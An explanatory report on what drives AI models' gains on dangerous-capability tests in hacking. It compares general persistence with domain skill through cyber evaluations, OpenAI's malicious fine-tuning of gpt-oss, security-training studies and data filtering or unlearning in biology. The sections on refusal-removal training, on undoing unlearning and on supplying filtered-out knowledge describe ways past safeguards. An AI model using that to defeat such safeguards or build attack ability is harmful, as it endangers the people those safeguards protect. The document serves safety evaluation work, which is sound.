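# General persistence and domain skill in AI's dangerous capability gains

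## What a rising hacking score measures, and how to take it apart

A dangerous capability test measures how well an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies test their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and specialist firms also run their own tests. The results influence who gets access to a model and under what protections.

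AI models' hacking scores have climbed fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, says the best models of two years earlier could barely finish beginner-level tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models could take over a well-protected simulated company network without human help.

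A newer model may score higher because it knows more about hacking, including more types of software flaw and how to turn each into a working attack. Or it may be better at long tasks of any kind, so that it keeps making progress where an older model would have stopped or lost track of the task. Probably both have improved, but the higher score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Two kinds of hacking test

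Most hacking tests take one of two forms. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained exercise in which the solver finds and exploits a weakness in software to obtain a hidden string, the flag. The format comes from competitions for people. *Cybench* (2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. Some only require guessing a simple password by brute force, while others require taking a program apart and altering it to get past a locked feature. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sorts its tasks into four types: attacking web services, analyzing an unfamiliar program, attacking a running program through its inputs, and breaking weak encryption.

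A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that the full attack would take people about 20 hours. Zero Energy, the harder range that the OpenAI models solved, has no deliberately planted route. The models received one objective, to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and had to work out the rest. The faster of the two models had a median run time of 15.4 hours (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

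AISI regards even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks as tests of specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security firm Irregular, makes a similar distinction between "atomic" challenges, each a well-scoped task, and multi-stage scenarios that also require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. Hacking skill and stamina can both affect scores on either kind of test, because a hard capture-the-flag task can take a great deal of trial and error and every step in a multi-stage scenario still requires some hacking.

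The score also depends on test conditions such as the model's scaffold and token budget. A model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model working in such a loop is an agent. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for its ranges.

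Elicitation is testers' effort to get the most out of a model through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. It matters because low scores often understate a model's ability. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) cites many earlier evaluations that underestimated a model, as later work showed by getting much more out of it. Part of the rise between two published scores may therefore come from a better scaffold or a larger budget, with no change in the model. Researchers also haven't settled how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists this among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

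### What persistence and domain skill consist of

Persistence here means the general ability to keep working productively on a long task, not the security term for keeping access to a hacked machine. It has four parts, and an agent can be good at one and bad at another.

The simplest part of persistence is continuing to work at all. Agents often stop before using their full budget. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) calls a reply in which the model calls no tool a "stop response". The model may, for example, declare the work complete or further progress infeasible. Under the usual rules, such a reply ends the attempt.

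Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from execution, which means carrying out those steps, and argues that people often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. A third part is tracking the state of the task. A password that the agent finds on one machine at step 6 may open another machine at step 20, if the agent still has it and remembers what it is for. Chen and colleagues call the general property coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Typical failures are losing track of an earlier decision and declaring a half-finished job done. The last part is recovering from errors, which means noticing that a step has failed, finding out why, and trying something else.

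Of these, planning is the hardest to separate from knowledge of the field. A model that plans software projects very well may still not plan to search the first machine it enters for stored passwords, because that step depends on knowing how attacks usually go.

Domain skill is what a model knows and can do in one field. In hacking, it includes recognising a type of software flaw and building a working exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to gain access. Domain knowledge is the factual part of domain skill, and testers can measure it with questions. The rest is practical technique. A student can correctly explain how a memory error lets an attacker run code, then spend a week failing to exploit such an error in a particular program.

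Researchers who study weapons of mass destruction have long made this distinction about people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades potential attackers by explicit knowledge, which can be written down, and tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. One scheme it draws on describes a sub-expert as someone with advanced theoretical knowledge of the discipline but no practical experience of developing weapons. Tests of models sometimes cover both kinds of knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model against Meta's risk framework, pairs tests of security knowledge with capture-the-flag tasks.

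Domain skill is hard to separate from general ability in practice. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* catalogues the hacking skills that the firm thinks are worth testing. It leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not unique to security, though it notes that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. It also leaves out ordinary coding skill, and acknowledges that there is no good way to set the boundary. A capable model given a long recording of network traffic, along with logs and configuration files, will write a program to sort through them, and that coding is a large part of the hacking task. Coding skill therefore doesn't fit well under either domain skill or general ability, and if an experiment doesn't account for it, researchers can attribute its effects to the wrong cause.

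Training doesn't separate persistence from domain skill either. One likely source of persistence is long-horizon agentic training, which rewards a model for finishing tasks that take many steps with tools. If some of those tasks involve security, or something close to it such as tracing an obscure bug, the same training also builds domain skill.

### How far retries alone can carry an attack

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect of persistence could be. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a model has an 80% chance of completing each step, and one failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of completing the attack is then 0.8^32, or about 0.08%.

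Now suppose the model can try each step up to three times, and that the tries are independent. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.2^3 = 0.008. Each step now succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.992^32, or about 77%. With two tries per step, it would succeed 27% of the time. The model is no better at hacking, since its chance on any single try is still 80%. It also needs few extra tries, because most steps still work the first time. A successful run takes about 39 tries on average, against a minimum of 32.

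Domain skill could produce the same rise. A model skilled enough to complete 99.2% of steps on the first try also finishes 77% of its attacks. Someone who sees only the final scores, 0.08% for the old model and 77% for the new one, can't tell which change took place.

Sinha and colleagues derive the general rule for a model that succeeds at every step with the same probability *p*, independently, and cannot correct a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*, so the longest task it completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At a 50% standard, a model with 80% success per step manages about 3 steps, and a model with 99.2% manages about 86. Going from 99.2% to 99.6% doubles the length, although the difference would hardly show in a test of single steps.

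Researchers usually measure this length by how long a human expert would take, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents run a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Ord took the fit to the data as a sign that tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

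The constant rate has not held up. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which found that the risk of failure falls over the course of a task for every model examined. This need not mean that agents have become good at recovery. A test suite that mixes easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant, because the attempts that have not failed after a long time are mostly attempts at the easier tasks.

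Differences between steps matter just as much in the 32-step example, where the result depends mostly on the assumption that tries are independent. Two models can both average 80% success per step for different reasons. One has an 80% chance of success on every try at any step. The other always succeeds at four steps in five and always fails at the fifth, because it doesn't know how to do it. If attacks draw their steps at random, both models complete 0.08% of 32-step attacks with one try per step. With three tries per step, the first model completes 77%, while the second still completes only 0.08%. Retries don't help with a step that the model lacks the knowledge to solve, and one such step is enough to block the attack.

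Retrying can get a model past a difficult step as long as its chance of success on each try is above zero. If that chance is 1%, the model has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and about a 50% chance in 69. A large enough token budget can therefore substitute for knowledge, though the extra tokens add to the cost.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two extremes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes models that got stuck in loops of minor variations, so their second and third tries were nearly copies of the first. Sinha and colleagues found that a record of earlier mistakes makes further mistakes more likely, though this effect disappeared in recent models that reason at length before they answer. A failed try can also spoil the next one by crashing the service under attack or locking an account. But an error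 message may improve the next try by showing what went wrong. Using that message takes some domain skill, as does noticing a failure that produces no message.

### Why credit depends on the order of the experiments

Suppose next that researchers could add knowledge and persistence to an old model separately and test all four combinations. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old knowledge | Added knowledge |
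|---|---|---|
| Old persistence | 5% | 10% |
| Added persistence | 20% | 60% |

The full improvement is 55 percentage points. If the researchers add persistence first, it raises the score from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points. If they add it last, it raises the score from 10% to 60%, a gain of 50. Knowledge adds 5 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes last. The models are the same in both cases, so the difference in credit comes only from the order in which the researchers made the changes.

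The usual remedy is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. In this example persistence gets (15 + 50)/2 = 32.5 points and knowledge gets (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5, which add up to the full 55. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used the method to divide the improvement in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for algorithms and computing power in text models.

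Of the 55 points, knowledge alone accounts for 5 and persistence alone for 15. The other 35 appear only when both are present, and the averaging rule splits them equally by convention. The size of this joint part also depends on the scale. The computer vision study repeated its division in log-odds, a scale on which a move from 5% to 10% counts as much as a move from 90% to 95%. Using log-odds for the table above barely changes the average share of persistence, from 59% to 62%, but reduces the joint part from 64% of the improvement to 31%. Anyone who claims that the two ingredients multiply each other's effect should therefore specify the scale.

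Experiments that remove an ingredient from a finished model give only the "last" figures. Removing persistence from the best model in the table lowers its score by 50 of the 55 points gained, or 91% of the improvement, and removing knowledge lowers it by 40, or 73%. The two shares sum to 164% because some of the improvement depends on both ingredients and is counted in both shares. *The causal pie model*, which describes an approach to causation from epidemiology, gives the example of an electric light that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. The light goes out if any one of the five is removed, so each is wholly responsible for it and the shares sum to 500%. One research team could therefore report that hacking ability is "mostly" persistence and another that it is "mostly" knowledge, and both could be right about their own experiments.

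How much of a gain is attributed to persistence also depends on the starting model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that estimates of algorithmic progress depend strongly on compute scale and the choice of reference model. In the table, if the comparison starts with a model that already has the added knowledge, the score starts at 10% and persistence explains the whole rise to 60%. That result would be correct, but it would provide little evidence about whether a model without that knowledge could have made the same gain.

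### Experiments that change one ingredient

An ablation is an experiment that removes, adds or varies one ingredient to see how much the result depends on it. Several kinds of ablation are relevant to persistence and domain skill.

- Adding domain training means training a finished model further on hacking material, while the starting model, the scaffold and the test stay fixed.
- Removing domain knowledge means training two models alike, with the same design and computing power and nearly the same data, except that one of them never sees documents about the dangerous field.
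- Supplying tools or plans gives a model from outside what it may lack, and keeps the model itself fixed.
- Varying the token budget holds the model, the scaffold and the tasks fixed and changes only how much the agent may read and write.
- Forcing continuation holds the model and the maximum budget fixed and changes what happens when the agent tries to stop.
- Comparing fields holds the model fixed and sets its results in hacking beside those in biology or ordinary software work.
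- Comparing generations holds the tasks, the scaffold and the budget fixed, and lets everything inside the model change at once.

In practice, these designs rarely separate persistence from domain skill cleanly. Further training on long hacking problems teaches both persistence and technique. Giving the model an attack plan supplies domain knowledge but also spares it the planning, so either could explain a gain. Supplying documents comes closer to isolating domain knowledge. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko and Islam, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs in which a capture-the-flag agent received between 591 and 36,001 tokens of documentation, and found little benefit from the longer versions. Even here, a null result may only mean that the model already knew what the documents contained, or that it lacked technique that a document cannot convey.

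Budgets and stopping rules also interact, because a larger budget does nothing for an agent that gives up early, and an instruction to continue helps little once the budget has run out. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reran five failed attacks on Windows with twice the number of tool calls, wording that urged persistence, and automatic continuation, and one of the five succeeded. Because all three conditions changed together, the paper presents the rerun as a sensitivity test and makes no claim about the effect of budget alone. Kang and colleagues come closer to isolating the stopping rule, since both versions of their agent have the same limit of 2,000 turns. But their continuing version also summarises its history when it grows too long, so memory changes too.

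The experiment that best isolates execution is also the one least like hacking. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given all the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the sequence of words, it could fail only in execution. This kind of experiment can establish that execution over many steps is a separate ability from knowledge, but it cannot measure how much of an attack on a company network depends on that ability.

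### Why thresholds and safeguards depend on the answer

A threshold trigger is the test result or event that makes a developer or government treat a model as dangerous and apply stronger safeguards. Existing triggers are mostly defined by what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's framework rates a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, and OpenAI strengthened its protections after judging that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. The reason a model can do these things doesn't affect whether it has crossed the threshold, but it matters a great deal for predicting or preventing the crossing. If domain skill drives the rise, hacking tests are the right place to look for warning signs, and a developer can limit the danger by leaving security material out of training or by keeping a security-trained version for vetted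 users. If persistence drives it, every improvement in agents for office work or ordinary programming also makes them better hackers, so a company that never trained for hacking may still cross the threshold. Results on long, harmless tasks could then give the earliest warning, and limits on long unattended runs would do more than filters on training data. If the two work together as in the invented table, withholding knowledge alone would cut success from 60% to 20%, but only until someone supplied the missing knowledge.

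## Training gpt-oss to hack: the 2025 fine-tuning experiment

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so its developer has to consider what other people could turn it into. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in hacking and biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The hacking half is the clearest test so far of adding domain training to a capable agent, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive general training as an agent.

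The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag tasks from high-school, college-level and uncategorised sets. The model had a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for pages that gave away solutions. The researchers used the Cybench tasks to decide when to stop training, and held back a set of professional-level tasks and five cyber ranges for the final test. They compared the model with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold for hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

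### Little gain from any method

OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag task 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 tries succeeds. On the professional tasks, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error bars, and it still scored 3 percentage points below o3. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges. OpenAI's paper implies that some attempts succeeded when testers added a rough plan of the attack, but its model card states that no model solved any range even with hints.

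Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by an internal precursor of o3, and in one variant had gpt-oss reword those runs first. Separately, they had the model propose several next actions at each step and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

The remaining option was simple repetition, and the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional tasks. They got this figure by fitting the formula pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*) to their results, where *p* is the chance of success on one try and *α* accounts for the similarity between repeated tries. The tries would be independent if *α* were 1, but at a hypothetical *α* of 0.5, 367 tries would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. An attacker who searches open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make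 367 tries, but on a live system hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention. The formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every task, so if gpt-oss lacked the skill for some tasks altogether, 367 would be too low.

### Failures of general ability

Most of the failures the researchers observed had little to do with security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands and used the tools incorrectly. It abandoned promising approaches too soon, sometimes guessing at the answer instead, and it underused the hints on the ranges. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice added little, since gpt-oss had already had so much general agent training.

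This diagnosis is the study's main support for the view that a lack of persistence limits hacking more than a lack of domain skill does. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each type, so the evidence is weaker than a count would be. When a run times out, we also can't see what the model would have got wrong later, including any exploit it did not know how to build. Giving up on a promising approach is also partly a failure of domain skill, because recognising which approaches are promising takes some expertise.

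The training also gave the model practice in persistence, so it should have discouraged guessing early and waiting on slow commands, but these failures continued. The null result is therefore evidence against the effectiveness of a short course of agent practice as well as a short course in hacking. The study did not run a more direct test, which would have been to train gpt-oss on long tasks with no security content and then repeat the hacking tests.

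The ranges don't answer the question either. One involves a badly written web server and stolen cloud credentials and, by the paper's description, needs little reasoning or planning. Another needs a chain of several steps but no deep expertise in any one area. It would have been informative if models had solved only one of these, but they scored 0% on both.

### Why the biology scores rose

In biology, further training raised scores substantially. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, for example, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the web browser and to training that removed refusals. Neither could improve hacking much, because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks and made little use of the browser.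 Even after training, 74% of the time it did not try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

The contrast therefore reflects the kind of test as much as the field. The biology tests consist of questions, and a model does better on them if it is willing to answer and can look things up. Looking things up supplies domain knowledge, but from the web rather than from the training. gpt-oss remained worse than the human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built a training set for that skill. The biology results are thus poor evidence that brief domain training works well in biology, especially as OpenAI had cut back the biology data in the model's original training.

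### How far the null result carries

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited gpt-oss's full capabilities. Their hacking tasks were few and covered the field unevenly, with plenty of cryptography and no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffold was basic. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities. OpenAI also declined a reviewer's proposal to use stronger scaffolding throughout the evaluations because it expected limited further gains.

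The statistics also don't rule out a real improvement. Some of the confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, and the hacking tests are among the noisier ones. Pass@12 can also hide progress on tasks the model already sometimes solves. If training doubled the chance of success per try from 20% to 40%, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to nearly 100%. A null result on one model from mid-2025 may not hold for others, including much stronger ones such as GPT-6 Astra, which has a security-tuned version.

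### Weaker models gained more

The small number of training tasks is probably not the main reason for the null result. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues got a clear gain with almost the same number, 274 challenges, in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate 486 successful runs by two larger models. Its average score on three capture-the-flag benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, with one try per task.

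The same team had earlier reached 33.4% with the same starting model and no working challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 solutions that competitors had published. One language model played the hacker and another played the computer. The second model could see the solution and give a hint when the first got stuck. This produced 9,464 simulated hacking sessions for training. Smaller Qwen3 models gained 9 to 10 points from them.

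OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful runs, without much effect. The two studies used similar methods and numbers of tasks, and the most obvious difference is the starting model. Perhaps training on the hacking runs gave Qwen3-32B ways of working that gpt-oss already had. But the studies also scored the models differently, and a gain visible with one try might have shrunk with twelve.

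*CyberForge* (2026), a similar project, indicates how much the starting model can matter. It reports that security training raised Google's Gemma 4 12B from 8.7% to 16.7% on SEC-bench, a test built on flaws in real software. The larger Gemma 4 31B scored 58.0% before any such training, so training the smaller model closed only about a sixth of the gap between them.

The strongest counter-example is *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, September 2026), which trained three recent Qwen models on 164,269 recorded runs, most of them in security. It reports average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym, in which an agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag tasks. The training covered tens of thousands of real vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's set lacked. Domain training on this scale can probably improve even recent models. But the data also included 28,177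 ordinary coding runs and came largely from stronger models, so the trained models may have picked up general habits along with security technique.

### Security content or practice as an agent

Security training can improve a model without teaching it about security. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on 54 high-school-level hacking tasks and then trained it on its own 33 successful runs. On 36 other tasks from the same collection, the trained model did better than the original however many tries it had. The model had produced every example itself, so the examples could not have taught it new facts. The training presumably made the model's better habits more frequent, and some of those may have been hacking habits. Longer training on the same 33 runs made the attempts less varied and reduced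 the benefit of retrying.

Missing knowledge can still hold a model back. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues gave six models published solutions as hints, with the flags removed. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. Only 150 challenges had a matching solution, so the effect on those challenges must have been considerably larger than the overall average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved the most without hints, also gained the most, going from 36.2% to 46.4%. Even the best agent therefore lacked something that a document could supply. However, a solution to the same challenge contains a plan as well as facts, which is much more than general knowledge of the field.

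The best comparison of content with practice concerns repairing software flaws, not attacking them. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 runs each, one on general terminal work and another on repairing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. They then tested both on two sets of security repairs, LiveCVEBench and PatchEval, and on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are mostly unrelated to security.

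| Training of Qwen3-32B | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| General terminal runs | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| Security repair runs | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |

General training alone produced 54% of the gain from security training on LiveCVEBench and half of it on PatchEval. The rest is an upper estimate of what security content contributed, because the security runs also resembled the tests more closely and came from over 1,000 different tasks, compared with 400 for the general runs. Part of their advantage may therefore come from familiarity with the format or from the variety of tasks.

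Security training also made the model work longer on each task. The original Qwen3-32B took about 16 steps per task and submitted repairs without checking them. The trained models took about 58 steps, exploring the code and testing their repairs before submitting. Much of what the models learned from security training was evidently persistence, which fits the near-equal scores on Terminal-Bench.

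Knowledge can reduce the persistence a task requires. Luo and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested did worse on flaws published after the model's release, which they attributed mainly to unfamiliar code. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on average for older flaws and 10.3 for newer ones.

### Transfer between software and security work

One result in the Cyber-Zero paper suggests that hacking depends on more than persistence, since training on long software tasks did not improve it. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model further trained to fix bugs in software projects, solved 12.7% of the hacking tasks, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that training solved 23.2%. After security training, they solved 26.3% and 27.9% respectively. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security.

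A sceptic might object that the experiment was not a clean test of persistence, and the details support that objection.

The largest loss, 34.1% against 68.1%, was on the high-school-level tasks, which need the least expertise. A smaller version of the software-trained model scored 0% on all three benchmarks because it no longer followed basic instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A model that has learned only one way of working may fail in an unfamiliar scaffold, even if it is persistent.

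General practice does seem to carry over to other tasks when the scaffold stays the same. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports that training on long terminal tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real projects, from 5.8% to 13.0%, although the training did not target that test.

*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) examined which features of coding practice help on other coding tasks. When the researchers removed file-editing actions from the training runs, bug-fixing scores fell sharply. Practice in writing short scripts helped little with work on whole projects. For the same amount of data, longer runs transferred substantially better than short ones, which is consistent with persistence being part of what transfers.

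## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: biology and security compared

More hacking practice may add little to a capable agent. The opposite experiment is to remove domain knowledge while leaving general ability intact, and measure how much of the dangerous ability disappears. Researchers have tried this mostly in biology, and they have measured the results almost entirely with question-and-answer tests.

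### Filtering and unlearning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. A developer can filter documents about the dangerous subject out of that collection beforehand. The alternative, unlearning, tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from a finished model. RMU, an unlearning method from 2024, trains the model until dangerous text produces a random pattern in its internal activity, while ordinary text produces much the same activity as before.

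After unlearning, a model may do little better than chance on questions about the subject and still hold most of the knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU and eight other unlearning methods to three recent open-weight models. They then took the resulting models that were still usable and trained them further on ordinary instructions, without any life-science material. They compared these methods with their own, REX, which gathers the dangerous knowledge into newly added parts of the model, deletes those parts, and finishes with a light round of RMU. The table gives some scores for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%.

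| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Biology questions | Security questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| After RMU | 44.1% | 27.5% |
| After RMU and further training | 78.3% | 40.6% |
| After REX | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| After REX and further training | 42.8% | 27.3% |

Training on harmless data restored most of the biology score that the unlearning method RMU had removed, so a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Filtering is the better ablation because a model trained on filtered data never had the knowledge. But filtering requires training a new model from scratch, so the published experiments use small models.

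### What filtering removes in biology

The best-documented case is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the main training text. In the final stage of training, a weaker filter used a second model to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have removed, so it removed 4.96% of that stage's text instead of 9.36%. The filtered models were trained on as many tokens in total as the unfiltered one.

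The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology with both harmless and dangerous uses. Always picking the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version had the model rate each answer separately. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the second version, and they showed no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

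The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after pretraining could withstand. But the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the standard test, so there was little knowledge to lose.

Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting compute about 7,000-fold, and both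 effects grew with model size. Results were more modest when Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. None of these studies tested persistence, but it looks more like a tendency than a fact. A developer could hardly pick out a small set of documents that teaches a model to check its work, so a filter for dangerous subjects would probably not affect persistence.

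### Looking up what is missing

A filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Filtering had removed stored facts but not the general ability to read a passage and apply it.

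An agent with web search can look up knowledge that was left out of its training, but this takes extra work. The agent has to notice that it lacks something, search for it, choose a reliable source and apply what it finds. An agent that is good at long tasks can repeat these steps many times, so persistence can partly replace domain knowledge.

The open-book test covered only the last of those steps, so it is unclear how far this extends. Each passage contained the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. An agent that has never heard of a technique may not think to search for it. An agent with a browser may also not use it much, as gpt-oss rarely used its own on hacking tasks. Documents also convey practical technique poorly.

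O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person with a search tool could use it directly, in which case the model adds little. This is a fair point about a model that only answers questions, but it is weaker for an agent that carries out the attack, because the agent does the whole task for its user, not just the reading.

One defence, circuit breaking, interferes with a model's use of supplied information. It trains the model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled whenever the dangerous subject comes up. Filtered models with this extra training were less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

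### Half the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss offers a rougher test on a much more capable model. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material in pretraining and also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's o4-mini did not have the same cut, but performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics. If the cut had mattered much, gpt-oss should have fallen behind in biology. Wallace and colleagues trained o4-mini against refusals in the same way, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and found that gpt-oss was not below the trend.

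They conclude that filtering brought no easy benefits, and that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. However, a model trained on half as much biology can still learn most of the same facts. If halving the data is roughly equivalent to halving the compute spent on the subject, the setback is about twofold, compared with the 30-fold and 7,000-fold setbacks Rathi and Radford measured. The two OpenAI models may also differ in many other ways. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about mild reductions in biology data, but very little about removing dangerous material altogether.

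### Why security is harder to separate

Filtering by a list of key terms works in biology because the vocabulary is distinctive. More than 91% of the documents in the *Deep Ignorance* training set passed this filter without further checks. Developers of models that work on genetic sequences can use an even simpler filter, by organism. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

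Even biology has no clear boundary. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only biology articles with a stricter one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. When Jin, Ma and colleagues removed biology knowledge, most of the loss on a general knowledge test came from ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of its questions.

The problem is worse in security, because much of its vocabulary and subject matter belongs to ordinary programming. "Injection", "payload" and "overflow" have everyday technical uses. Programmers need to know how a program manages memory in order to write correct code, and attackers need the same knowledge to exploit a mistake. A bug report may include the steps that trigger a flaw, and the change that repairs the flaw shows where it was. A filter that caught all such material would also remove much of what a model needs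 for debugging.

The two fields also differ in how easily a model could work out what it never read. Scientists usually have to run experiments to learn how a particular mutation changes a virus. A software flaw follows from the program's code and the rules of the language, so a good programmer who keeps trying can sometimes find it without having read about that type of flaw. Some exploitation methods took specialists years to develop, though, and a model that had never read about them would have to reinvent them, so filtering security material out of the training data would probably still slow it down.

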